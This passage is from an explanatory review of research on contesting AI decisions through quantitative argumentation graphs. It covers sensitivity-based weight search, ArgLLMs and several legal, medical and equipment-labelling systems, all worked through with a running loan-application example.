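The sensitivity of a direct attack is never positive, and that of a direct support is never negative. For links further from the claim, the sign reverses with each attack on the path to the claim. If the training argument is added to the graph with a base score of 0.7, its attack on the employment argument has a sensitivity of +0.28. The sensitivity of the employment argument's own attack shrinks from −0.4 to −0.12, because the training argument has removed most of the employment argument's strength.

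### The algorithm

The search repeats four steps:

1. Compute the claim's strength, and stop if it is within 0.01 of the target.
2. Raise one link's weight by 0.00001, recompute the claim, divide the change in strength by 0.00001 and restore the weight. Do this for every link.
3. Move each weight by its sensitivity times a step size, in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target. A weight that would pass 0 or 1 stops there.
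4. Return to the first step, for at most 1,000 rounds.

Suppose the target for the loan is 0.52 and the step size is 0.25. Both weights start at 1.

| Round | Weight of the attack | Weight of the support | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.52 |

The support's weight would also rise, but it is already at its maximum. The refusal is reversed once the attack's weight falls below 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 equals the income argument's 0.6. The target needs a margin above the bank's cut-off, because with a target of 0.505 the search could stop at 0.496, which is still a refusal.

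The search can also get stuck. In the earlier case where the employment and default arguments both have a strength of 1 and mask each other under DF-QuAD, both sensitivities are 0, so the weights never change. Yin and colleagues restart failed searches from different weights. Starting both attacks at 0.5 would solve this case, because each would then have a sensitivity of −0.25.

### The experiments

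Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on two kinds of randomly generated graph. The first kind imitated recommender systems and had 10 to 100 arguments and about as many links. They generated 100 graphs of each size and used three semantics, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. The search always reached its target. Some graphs took up to four attempts, but the highest average for any of the semantics was only 1.014, under DF-QuAD. Average run times stayed below 1.5 seconds.

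The second kind of graph had arguments arranged in layers, like a neural network. The largest had 65 arguments and up to 904 links. The search again succeeded on every graph, and only one of the 3,000 needed a second attempt. In the slowest setting, the search took 12.5 seconds on average.

These tests were fairly easy. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, which guaranteed a solution. Given how the links were drawn, about 13 per cent of the claims in the first set probably had no attackers or supporters, so the algorithm had nothing to do for them. Random base scores and weights are almost never exactly 1, so the graphs would rarely have contained the trap in the loan example. The search could change every weight, whereas a bank would probably keep some fixed by policy.

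All the graphs were acyclic, meaning they had no loops. The proofs require this because strengths in a graph with loops may never settle, and the sensitivities may not exist. If the employer denied having asked for the training, the loan graph would contain a loop and the guarantees would not apply. The approximation in step 2 could still run if the strengths settled.

### Changing base scores instead

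In *CE-QArg*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) ask which changes to base scores would reverse a decision. They distinguish three goals: reaching the desired strength exactly, passing it by no more than a small margin, and passing it by any amount. The third is enough for a loan decision that depends on a cut-off.

An acyclic graph always has a trivial answer under the usual semantics, which is to give the claim the desired strength as its base score and set every other base score to 0. For the loan, this would mean starting the claim at 0.52 and ignoring both employment and income. To avoid such answers, Yin, Potyka and Toni look for new base scores close to the old ones. Their algorithm decides whether to raise or lower an argument's base score by counting the attacks along its path to the claim.

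The smallest change that would reverse a decision is not necessarily reasonable, though. The bank would grant the loan if the employment argument's base score fell below 0.6 or the income argument's rose above 0.8, each a change of just over 0.2. It would also grant the loan if the claim's own base score rose from 0.5 to just above 0.625. This last change is the smallest, but it would mean favouring loans in general and has nothing to do with this applicant's career.

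Yin, Potyka and Toni give a loan example that shows why a list of important arguments may not be enough. A high salary supports the loan, but a risk of layoffs attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score attacks the loan, and late payments support the credit score argument. The loan claim's final strength is 0.165, below the 0.5 the bank requires. The credit score argument has by far the largest negative effect, but lowering its base score to 0 would raise the claim's strength only to 0.345, because the late payments argument would still support the credit score argument. No change to a single base score would reverse the refusal, but lowering the base scores of the credit score argument to 0 and the late payments argument from 0.4 to 0.09 would be just enough.

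The search becomes much less reliable when some scores are fixed. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for base scores that would put several conclusions in a desired order, such as "accept the application" above "reject the application". In tests on layered random graphs with DF-QuAD, the search succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of graphs when it could change every base score. When it could change only the intermediate layers, it succeeded in 83 to 87 per cent of graphs with three conclusions, but in only 24 to 33 per cent of those with eight. When it could change only the first layer, it succeeded in 0 to 3 per cent.

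The first layer would typically hold the facts about an applicant, so this last case resembles a bank that lets people dispute their data but not its policy. Some of these failures may have occurred because no solution existed, and others because the search got stuck or ran out of rounds. A failed search therefore would not justify a bank in telling an applicant that no correction would help.

### Explaining a verdict that has already changed

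After a successful challenge, the bank and the applicant may want to know which of several changes reversed the decision. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) defines three kinds of explanation for why the ranking of two conclusions changed. A dummy argument with a fixed strength of 0.5 can represent the bank's cut-off, so that the bank lends when the claim ranks above the dummy argument.

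Suppose the bank updates the loan graph in three ways. It adds the training argument with a base score of 0.7, adds "savings would cover six months of repayments" as a supporter with a score of 0.6, and lowers the income argument from 0.6 to 0.4 after finding an error. Under DF-QuAD, the possible combinations give these results:

| Changes made | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | Refuse |
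| Training | 0.68 | Grant |
| Savings | 0.52 | Grant |
| Income | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Training and savings | 0.80 | Grant |
| Training and income | 0.58 | Grant |
| Savings and income | 0.48 | Refuse |
| All three | 0.76 | Grant |

A **sufficient** explanation is a set of changes that reverses the verdict on its own. Training alone is sufficient, and so is savings alone. A **counterfactual** explanation is a sufficient one whose removal would bring back the old verdict even if the other changes stayed. Training qualifies, since the bank would still refuse the loan with only savings and the income correction. Savings does not, because the bank would approve the loan without it. A **necessary** explanation is a set that shares at least one change with every sufficient explanation. Here that set is training and savings together, since the bank would still refuse if both were missing.

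These distinctions matter if someone later questions the evidence. If the certificate proves to be forged, the decision goes back to a refusal, but a mistake about the savings would not change the decision. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón provided a working implementation but did not evaluate it in a real application, because they saw few real uses of QBAFs to test it on.

### Enforcement in Dung's framework

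Dung's framework has no numbers to adjust, so the equivalent task is to find what someone must add to make an argument accepted. Researchers call this enforcement, and Kampik and colleagues present their search for strength changes as a contribution to research on it.

Suppose no argument attacks either of the bank's two reasons for refusing the loan: employment was not continuous, and the applicant is in default on another loan. The training argument attacks only the first reason, so to enforce the claim someone must also add an attack on the second, such as "the applicant repaid the other loan in March".

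A program can easily find some addition that reverses a decision. Unless the claim attacks itself, it is enough to add one unattacked argument that attacks every attacker of the claim. The program can construct this argument in one pass through the attackers.

Finding the smallest addition can be much harder. For example, the graph may already contain rebuttals that each answer several of the bank's reasons but are each blocked by their own objection. Someone who wants to defeat as few objections as possible must pick the smallest group of rebuttals that together answer every reason. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Enforcement with the fewest new attacks is therefore NP-hard under grounded semantics.

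The easy solution works regardless of the new argument's content, which could be "the applicant would like the loan" as long as the graph recorded the right attacks. Enforcement can identify the reasons an applicant has to answer, but not whether the applicant has a good answer to any of them.

### Is this contesting a decision?

The same problem arises with weights and base scores. A second applicant might have the same scores but a career break that followed a dismissal for theft. The algorithm would propose the same edit for both applicants, lowering the weight on the attack to 0.7. Only the first applicant has a certificate that might justify the lower weight, so the edit cannot itself be a ground for contesting the refusal.

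*Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2025 paper, describes contestable AI as requiring decisions to align with users' subjective preferences. This makes sense for the paper's film recommender, whose weights represent how much a user cares about acting or writing. A user saying that acting matters less is a good reason to lower its weight. But in the loan graph, the weight represents how relevant a career break is to the decision to lend, and the applicant's wish for a lower weight is no evidence that the break is less relevant.

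There are usually many solutions. The loan claim also reaches 0.52 if the support's weight is 0.5 and the attack's is 0.325, which would mean the applicant's income should count half as much. Yin and colleagues suggest user studies to learn which solutions people find most intuitive or acceptable. For a loan, someone would also have to show that the chosen weights were justified. Yin and colleagues also warn that their method could be used to steer outcomes covertly, and they propose ways to track and expose changes to the weights.

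The results can still help someone prepare a challenge. The applicant can use the sensitivity of −0.4 to identify the employment argument as the one to challenge, and the threshold of 0.75 to see that the bank would have to reduce that argument's attack by more than a quarter. The applicant could then ask why the break counts in full and offer the certificate as a reason to count it less. The second applicant would learn from the same figures only what number would secure the loan.

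## Which systems let people contest a language model's decision this way?

The loan calculations started from given arguments and scores. In argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs), a language model supplies both, and DF-QuAD computes a verdict from them. Freedman and colleagues introduced ArgLLMs for checking factual claims, and several later systems build on them.

### ArgLLMs

Given a claim, the model writes one short argument for it and one against it, or declines if it finds no valid argument. A second prompt has the model rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, its confidence that each argument is valid, and this rating becomes the argument's base score. The simplest graph contains only the claim and these two arguments. A deeper version adds an argument for and an argument against each of the two, which makes seven in all, counting the claim.

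One published example tests the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model answered "false" both when asked directly and when prompted to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). The ArgLLM scored a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking argument at 0.70, and gave the claim a final score of 0.75, which counts as true. Under DF-QuAD, these figures imply that the claim started at about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised its score by only about 0.04.

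Freedman and colleagues illustrate how to contest a verdict with two examples of their own. In the one described earlier, cutting the base score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a wrong "false" verdict. In the other, adding a supporting argument changed the verdict from "false" to "true". These examples show that an edit can change the verdict, but someone who wrongly distrusted a sound argument could lower its score in the same way and make a correct verdict wrong.

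The accuracy results are now mainly of historical interest, because all the models are old: two from Mistral, two of Google's Gemma models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and, on medical claims only, GPT-4o. Each of the three datasets had 500 claims, half of them true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Averaging the published results over all 22 combinations of model and dataset gives these figures:

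| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.3% |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 66.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 68.9% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's stated confidence | 66.7% (three arguments), 66.0% (seven) |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0% (three arguments), 62.2% (seven) |

Freedman and colleagues describe ArgLLMs as comparable with chain-of-thought, which is fair for the version that starts from the model's own confidence. But that version is hardly more accurate than the confidence figure alone, so the arguments seem to add little accuracy. When the claim starts at 0.5, as in the loan example, the arguments alone determine the result, and accuracy is seven or eight points lower than with chain-of-thought. The larger model, GPT-4o, also did worse with a neutral start, scoring 74 per cent on medical claims with three arguments, compared with 85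 per cent with either a direct question or chain-of-thought.

Verdicts from the more accurate version are harder to contest because they rely heavily on a starting score for which the graph contains no reasons. A person could dispute the number, but would have no argument to attack.

Freedman and colleagues developed ArgLLMs at Imperial College London, where Zhou and colleagues (2025) later compared ways of estimating a model's confidence in each argument. Asking the model for its confidence worked better than considerably more complex methods. Lindsay and colleagues (2025) applied ArgLLMs to two tasks from a legal competition, one of which was to decide whether given articles of a statute entail a legal statement. Their versions beat more than half of the official entries and were about as accurate as chain-of-thought.

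### ArgLLM-App

*ArgLLM-App* describes a public web application that lets people use this method without writing code. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and the app shows the resulting graph next to a chat window. Beforehand, the user chooses the graph's size and one of three semantics, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. At the highest settings, every argument has four supporters and four attackers, over two layers, so the graph could contain 73 arguments. The app generates no more than two layers, to avoid overloading users.

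A user who disagrees with the verdict can do several things:

- move a slider to change the base score of an argument
- press a button to add a supporter or attacker to an argument
- type new information into the chat, which the app can turn into supporters or attackers
- upload a PDF, whose text the app includes in its prompts when it generates the graph

The app updates its verdict when the scores or arguments change. The paper mentions no way to delete an argument, but under DF-QuAD, setting an argument's slider to 0 has the same effect if nothing supports that argument. The paper describes sliders for evidence but mentions none for the claim's own starting score.

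The chat is probably the easiest option for someone who has never seen an argument graph. The loan applicant could just type "the break was training my employer asked for". But the app would then choose where to attach the argument, and that choice can determine the outcome, as in the loan calculations.

An uploaded document, such as the training certificate, has a less direct effect because the language model would first have to draw an argument from it. The paper calls uploaded documents trusted sources and describes no check on whether they are genuine.

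The three-page paper demonstrates the software and reports no evaluation, either of its accuracy or of how well people can use it. The version it describes works only with OpenAI's models and handles one decision and one user at a time, so an applicant and a loan officer could not argue over the same graph. The developers see value in adding support for multiple users.

### Contesting equipment records

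Akhtar and Freeman published their proposal for contestable agents in October 2026. Akhtar works for the database company MongoDB, and Freeman works for Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. The proposal's accompanying open-source code stores its data in MongoDB's product.

The decisions are about how to label a building's sensors and controls. A large building has hundreds of them, and manufacturers name them differently, so someone must match each name to a standard label. A wrong label could lead a monitoring system to report a false fault and send out a technician. In the proposed workflow, AI agents with separate roles write arguments for and against each possible label and cite their sources. A data steward, the employee responsible for the records, can accept, reject, modify or add arguments. The system recalculates the scores after each action, and no label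 enters the catalogue until the steward has finished.

Each candidate label's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. The system chooses the label with the highest margin.

The first case is a temperature sensor called AHU-1-DISCH-T. One agent sees only the name and takes DISCH to mean "discharge air", the air leaving the unit. Another reads the manual, where DISCH refers to the discharge side of a mixing box, so the sensor measures mixed air. Discharge air starts with a margin of 0.045 and mixed air with 0.044. The steward rejects the first agent's argument against mixed air because it rests on the abbreviation alone. This raises the mixed-air margin to 0.821. Adding an argument that cites the manual raises it to 1.758, and the system records the sensor as measuring mixed air.

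The steward would have had good reason to look closely at this case, but the display could hide that reason. The software rescales the margins, so the two nearly tied labels appear as 1.00 and 0.99. Akhtar and Freeman warn that a reviewer could mistake these figures for high confidence, and they recommend showing the raw margins as well.

The second case is a warranty claim for an air handler, a unit that conditions and circulates air. The fault might be a drifting sensor or a loose linkage on a damper, the flap that controls airflow. Sensor drift leads at first, with a margin of 0.907 against 0.839. One argument for it relies on a service bulletin, but the bulletin covers only serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, and this unit's number ends in 2407. The steward rejects that argument and adds one from the technician's notes, which say that replacing the sensor did not clear the fault. The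 margin for sensor drift drops to −1.016, so the loose linkage, still at 0.839, wins.

The first edit, the rejection, would have been enough on its own, since recalculating the scores with only that edit takes sensor drift to about −0.04. Keeping the bulletin argument but lowering its base score to 0 would have left the margin at about 0.65, because the logistic scoring rule still gives an argument with a base score of 0 a strength of about 0.5. A steward therefore can't remove an argument's influence by setting its base score to 0.

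Only part of this exists as working software, and all the data are synthetic. In the sensor example, the imaginary site has 247 points, 18 of them ambiguous, and the code runs the full workflow on one point.

| Part of the proposal | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents argue about a sensor label, a steward edits, the system rescores | Runs on one synthetic point |
| A permanent record of every edit | Proposed; the code overwrites an argument on a second edit |
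| Sending only uncertain cases to full argumentation | Proposed |
| Reusing verified decisions as precedents | Proposed; the code starts with a ready-made library and adds nothing to it |
| The warranty workflow and its records | Proposed; a script reproduces the scores |

If a steward changed an argument twice, an auditor reviewing a later dispute could not see the intermediate version, because the running code keeps no record of it. Akhtar and Freeman have not measured whether the workflow improves decisions or how much work it creates for reviewers.

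### Law, medicine, benefits and moderation

ACAL, a legal reasoning system presented in *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026), gives users a more guided way to contest a result. A language model selects agents from ten legal roles, such as prosecutor and compliance officer, to argue each side. The model then scores the arguments using a rubric that gives the lowest scores to incorrect legal analysis and the highest to precise analysis with authoritative citations. ACAL computes the verdict from these scores using quadratic energy semantics.

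A person contesting the result first chooses what is wrong with it: the facts, the legal rule, a precedent, a missing exception or defence, or the fairness of the procedure. ACAL then prompts them for supporting material or has the agents revise their arguments. Users can also accept, reject, edit or add arguments, and suggest different strengths for them or relations between them. After each accepted edit, the system recomputes the verdict and logs who changed what. The loan applicant could choose "missing exception" and send in the certificate without understanding the graph.

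Two features of ACAL weaken the connection between the graph and the verdict. Relations between arguments run in both directions, which creates loops, so Freedman and colleagues' guarantees about which way a change moves the claim's strength do not apply. Also, if the claim's strength falls between 0.49 and 0.51, another language model decides the case afresh. The loan claim that reached 0.502 under quadratic energy would go to this second model, even though the applicant had done just enough to win.

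Cao and colleagues report that ACAL was more accurate than several other prompting methods on two tasks from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. One task is to decide whether a statement is hearsay, and the other is to decide whether an online post concerns the courts. Neither task tests how well ACAL would handle an objection from the person whose case it is.

Some systems build an argument graph, but the graph does not determine the decision. In one design tested in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, the graph determines which evidence to accept, and a language model reads these findings before giving the final answer. A successful challenge to the evidence could therefore leave the answer unchanged. *ARGORA* (2026) turns a debate among several models into a set of QBAFs to find which chains of reasoning a conclusion depends on and how particular corrections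 would change it. This is closer to searching for the change that would reverse a decision than to contesting the decision.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* presents ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

Two other systems serve professionals who analyse documents. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (Vasileiou and Derendiaeva, 2026) extracts arguments from disaster-planning policies and classifies each as mainly about either public participation or compliance and control. Fixed rules use these classes to decide which arguments attack or support others. An expert who thinks the system has misread a passage can change an argument's class, a relation or a score, and DF-QuAD recomputes the graph. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets professionals and a language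 model work on a shared graph of claims, evidence, assumptions and rebuttals. The model can only propose edits, which take effect when a person accepts them. The system keeps its original extractions from the documents in a separate layer, so correcting an error does not erase them.

Researchers working on welfare benefits have taken other approaches. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), a language model extracts facts from an applicant's file. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of conditions linked by probabilities, then calculates eligibility. The result shows which legal conditions the applicant meets and with what probability, so the applicant could contest a specific one. An objection that fits none of the conditions would require changing the network, whereas an argument graph can accept a new argument at any time. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector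 AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) focus on the explanations that welfare applicants receive and argue that applicants and administrators need a shared legal structure to judge whether a decision was justified.

The closest work in online moderation is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which uses language models to help people report illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Its prompts borrow ArgLLMs' practice of giving at least one argument for and one against a decision, in this case reporting a post. This helps the person making the report, not the author whose post may be removed. There seems to be no such system for credit decisions yet.

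The argument-based systems also differ in who does the contesting:

| System | Who contests |
|---|---|
| ArgLLMs, by Freedman and colleagues | A user in principle, the researchers in the published examples |
| *ArgLLM-App* | Any user of the website |
| ArgEval | The researchers, in one case |
| Equipment records, by Akhtar and Freeman | A company employee, imaginary in both examples |
| ACAL, by Cao and colleagues | Affected people and legal professionals, by design |
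| Disaster policy, by Vasileiou and Derendiaeva | A subject expert |
| GroundWork, by Vink and colleagues | Professionals |

### Tests with people

Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate ArgLLMs with people, and Lindsay and colleagues have since taken a first step. In a pilot study, legal experts reviewed 20 explanations from the statute task and found the arguments on the correct side of the debate sound and faithful to the legal text in 17 of them. The result is encouraging about the arguments' quality, but the experts did not try to overturn verdicts. An applicant who has been wrongly refused also needs to spot the bad arguments for the refusal.

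Vink and colleagues studied four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. Participants distinguished a piece of evidence's role in an argument from its standing, which depended on its authority, credibility, recency and context. In the loan example, the certificate's single base score would have to express all of these qualities. The fixed structure sometimes conflicted with the experts' flexible way of working.

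*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), a larger study, recruited 200 members of the public online to argue with an AI assistant and kept the data from 184. They discussed whether a fictional venue would suit a company's team-building event. In each of up to five rounds, participants chose a counterargument from three options, and they also ranked four views of the venue. They rated their satisfaction and the quality of the interaction. But they had nothing at stake beyond a payment of four dollars, and they did not have to come up with their own objections, whereas the applicant would have to realise that the reason for the career break matters and find the certificate.

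People may also reason in ways that do not match a graph's rules. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), also at Imperial College London, studied whether forecasters' predictions cohere with the arguments they give. Removing incoherent predictions made forecasts more accurate, but in crowdsourced experiments people generally did not follow the coherence rule. Similarly, a loan applicant might rate the bank's argument as stronger than their own and still believe that the bank should lend, and the graph would still produce a refusal.

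In another study listed by Imperial College London, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of a cancer-risk calculator on members of the public and medical students. Format often mattered more than content, and participants seemed to prefer text to charts. Charts of risk factors are different from argument graphs, but the finding gives designers a reason to test a written version with applicants before showing them a graph.

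None of these studies asked people to contest a real decision about themselves, and no published trial of an argumentation system appears to have done so. Vasileiou and colleagues consider evaluation with people an open challenge. They also say systems must refine arguments over several exchanges rather than generate them only once, and must fit the norms of the professions that would use them.

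## Does a successful challenge change one case, the rule or the underlying model?

Suppose the certificate persuades the bank to grant the loan. A month later, another applicant has also taken time off for training at an employer's request. Whether the bank refuses that person depends on what it changed the first time. A local contestation changes the decision in one case only, while a global one changes something that later cases share, such as a lending rule, an argument's base score or the weights of a neural network.

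ArgLLMs allow only local contestation, because the language model writes a new graph for each case. If it writes the same arguments, the second applicant's claim scores 0.4 again. Unless this applicant makes the same challenge, the bank will refuse the loan because of a mistake it has already admitted. Akhtar and Freeman describe the same problem inside companies. A reviewer overrules an AI agent, but the correction stays in an email or a ticket that the agent never receives, so the agent repeats the mistake.

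Correcting one case is enough when the error is only in that person's file. If the bank had the wrong dates for the applicant's last job, it should correct the dates without changing how it treats career breaks. The objection about training is different because it applies to anyone in the same position.

### General graphs with conditions

ArgEval, the treatment recommender mentioned earlier, keeps its arguments from one case to the next. Its developers, Dejl, Williams and Toni, describe how it works in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*:

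1. A language model reads policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, and lists the available options.
2. For each option, it writes a general graph of arguments for and against, with a base score for each argument and a condition stating when the argument applies.
3. It rewrites each condition in a form that a program can check. One argument against surgery, for example, applies if the tumour involves a part of the brain essential to functions such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning.
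4. For a new case, it extracts the relevant facts from a description. A program then removes every argument whose condition the case does not meet, together with any arguments beneath it, and DF-QuAD scores what is left.

The bank could build a general loan graph in the same way. The employment argument would apply only to people with a career break, and the training argument only to those whose employer asked for the training. The table shows the claim's strength for three kinds of applicant, all with the same income.

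| Change | No break | Break for requested training | Break for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Training argument added for one applicant | 0.80 | 0.68 for that applicant, 0.40 for others | 0.40 |
| Training argument added to the general graph | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Employment argument lowered from 0.8 to 0.5 in the general graph | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both global changes would get our applicant the loan, but the last one would also give a loan to the earlier applicant dismissed for theft. A bank that makes a global correction therefore has to decide which other applicants it should affect.

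ArgEval's users can contest the list of options, the general graphs, the descriptions of the facts to extract, or the facts extracted for one person. Only the last kind of challenge affects just one case. Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if contesting one case can improve its results on others, by a measure chosen in advance. A bad change to a shared graph would also affect later cases, so a method can meet this definition and still allow edits that make its results worse.

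### The brain tumour test

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma. They invented 360 patients, one for every combination of four ages, three results for a tumour marker, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. A language model wrote a short description of each patient. With nine treatments per patient, there were 3,240 labels to predict, each marking a treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The labels came from rules that an oncologist helped write and then reviewed.

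One measure was the share of ArgEval's scores that matched the labels. A score from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". The ranges overlap to allow for medical uncertainty, but a score of exactly 0.5 seems to match all three labels. The other measure, ranking quality, compares the order of the treatments with the order the labels imply, and is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly.

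Label matches for the 16 versions of ArgEval ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. Two methods that gave the same language models the guideline passages and asked them directly scored 0.86 and 0.88. ArgEval's advantage was that it generated less text, because it builds its graphs only once. Even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as either direct method.

For the challenge, the researchers chose a version with moderate results and looked at one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval correctly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable options, surgery and a higher dose, above a chemotherapy drug that was reasonable.

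The two errors had different causes. In the graph for the higher dose, four supporting arguments outweighed two sound objections about elderly patients. The researchers raised the base scores of the objections a little and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the treatment scored just under 0.5. The graph for surgery contained the right objections, but the language model had not recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers therefore clarified the descriptions of two of the facts the model had to extract, and left the arguments unchanged.

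These edits corrected all nine recommendations for the patient. Across the whole dataset, the share of matching labels rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, a gain of about 251 labels out of 3,240, and ranking quality rose from 0.9654 to 0.9775. The edits also moved ArgEval ahead of asking the same language model directly, but by only about three labels.

The result shows that correcting one case can fix a repeated error, but the test conditions favoured success. The researchers chose both the case and a version with room to improve, and made the edits themselves. They measured the gain on the full dataset, including the patient they had used. That patient accounts for only nine labels, so the other patients' similarity to this one is a more serious problem. Every patient has a counterpart who differs only in sex, which should not affect the treatment. A third of the patients have a tumour in the thalamus,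 so the clearer descriptions could have corrected the same mistake about surgery up to 120 times.

The gain is also a net figure, which could hide some new errors. The arguments for the higher dose were based on patients' good general condition, so lowering those arguments' scores could also have affected younger, fitter patients for whom that dose was right. A stronger test would have clinicians make edits without seeing the labels, then measure the effect on a separate, more varied group of patients.

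### Learning an exception from one applicant

In ArgEval, a person has to decide which part of the graph to edit. In *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025), a program works out the new rule from the decision the challenger wants. The method uses assumption-based argumentation, in which arguments use rules, some of which hold only under an assumption. One argument attacks another by establishing the opposite of an assumption the other relies on.

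Their example is also a loan. From recorded facts and two past decisions, a loan for Claudia and a refusal for Bob, the program has learned two rules:

- An employed applicant gets the loan, assuming there were no career breaks.
- Leave counts as a career break.

Jo is employed but has been on maternity leave. The second rule defeats the assumption in the first, so Jo is not entitled to a loan under these rules. Jo contests the result. The program opens the second rule to exceptions and records Jo as one. It then searches the facts for a general description to replace Jo's name, and produces a new rule that leave counts as a career break unless it was maternity leave. Jo now gets the loan, and so would any other employed applicant whose only leave was maternity leave.

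If the program had made an exception only for Jo by name, the correction would have changed only Jo's case. The program can generalise the exception only as far as the past decisions allow. An exception for every employed applicant would also have covered Jo, but it would have given Bob a loan too, which the method rules out because every decision it learned from must stay the same.

This requirement also restricts who can contest a decision. Bob cannot contest his refusal, because it is one of the examples. If Bob had also been on maternity leave, his refusal would have blocked the general exception that helped Jo. Past mistakes can therefore prevent new ones from being corrected. Nothing stops the new rule from changing the results of applicants who are not among the examples.

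Our applicant could not use the training certificate either, unless the bank already recorded the reasons for career breaks. The method keeps the background facts fixed, and De Angelis and colleagues leave new evidence and changes of mind about past decisions to future work. Some challenges have no solution. For example, if a fixed rule gives a credit card to everyone who gets a loan, no learned exception can grant someone the loan and refuse them the card.

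In experiments on six standard datasets, this kind of revision was faster every time than relearning all the rules. On the slowest dataset, about mushrooms, relearning took roughly eight to ten minutes for each new example, while revision took less than 12 seconds. The two methods produced similar numbers of rules. But the new examples were records drawn at random, not objections from people, and the researchers did not measure whether revision made decisions about other records more accurate.

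### When a neural network makes the decision

A change to ArgEval's graphs or to learned rules takes effect because the system uses them to decide. The bank's credit model might instead be a neural network, which has layers of units called neurons that each combine weighted signals from the layer before. Researchers can still draw an argument graph from it. *SpArX* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) treats each neuron as an argument, each connection with a positive weight as a support and each with a negative weight as an attack. A full translation is as large as the network, so SpArX first merges neurons that behave alike. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) explains single decisions with arguments that reflect the network's inner layers, and people in its experiments could understand them.

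These graphs explain a model that still makes the decisions. If the applicant persuades the bank to weaken an attack in the graph, the loan claim becomes stronger there, but the network will still reject the same application. To change the decision, the bank has to do more than edit the graph.

The lender could override the network and grant this loan. An override works even for evidence the network has no input for, such as the certificate, but it changes only this case, so the network will still refuse the next applicant with a similar break.

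The decision-maker could stop using the network and decide by the graph, so that edits to the graph would apply to everyone. However, merging neurons makes the graph an approximation of the network, so the switch could change decisions about people who hadn't contested anything. The full translation would avoid this, but the graph would be too large for most applicants to use.

A system could also copy the edit back into the network. This is straightforward in a full translation, where each link matches one connection. After merging, one link stands for many connections. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025) tried dividing a link's new weight equally among those connections, but the result is only approximate. They did this to speed up the search for new weights.

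They also found that a merged graph can mislead people about what to contest. Merging preserved the overall ranking of arguments by importance fairly well, but at the highest level of merging, only about half of the ten most important arguments stayed in the top ten on three of the four datasets. Merging preserved the importance of individual attacks and supports less well. An applicant might therefore win a dispute over an attack or support that hardly matters in the network.

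The bank could also retrain its model with the corrected loan decision added to the training data, but Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, warn that fixes for individual predictions can together make a model worse overall. Their tool, described earlier, instead lets people switch off a text classifier's internal features. In the experiments on bias, the researchers disabled a feature if most crowd workers disagreed with how the classifier used it, then retrained the final layer on the original data.

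In one test, a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Disabling about 11 of its 30 features reduced two measures of gender bias, from 0.250 to 0.163 and from 0.338 to 0.149. But the same procedure increased gender bias in a classifier for abusive language. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers choosing which features to disable had left these on. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, bias fell on most measures, and classification performance fell by 4 per cent on one dataset and 1 per cent on another.

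A single feature can also detect several patterns, some useful and some harmful, and disabling it stops it from detecting any of them. For example, a feature that responds to career breaks might also respond to unpaid debts. Larger models also have more features to inspect. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that one widely used language model of the time had 768.

*Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2023) describes a method that lets experts contest the causal links a network has learned. The network learns to predict each variable from the others, and the weights of its connections yield a graph of apparent causes and effects. Experts cut the links they reject. The program then sets the matching weights to zero, retrains the rest and shows the experts the new graph. This repeats until they have no more objections.

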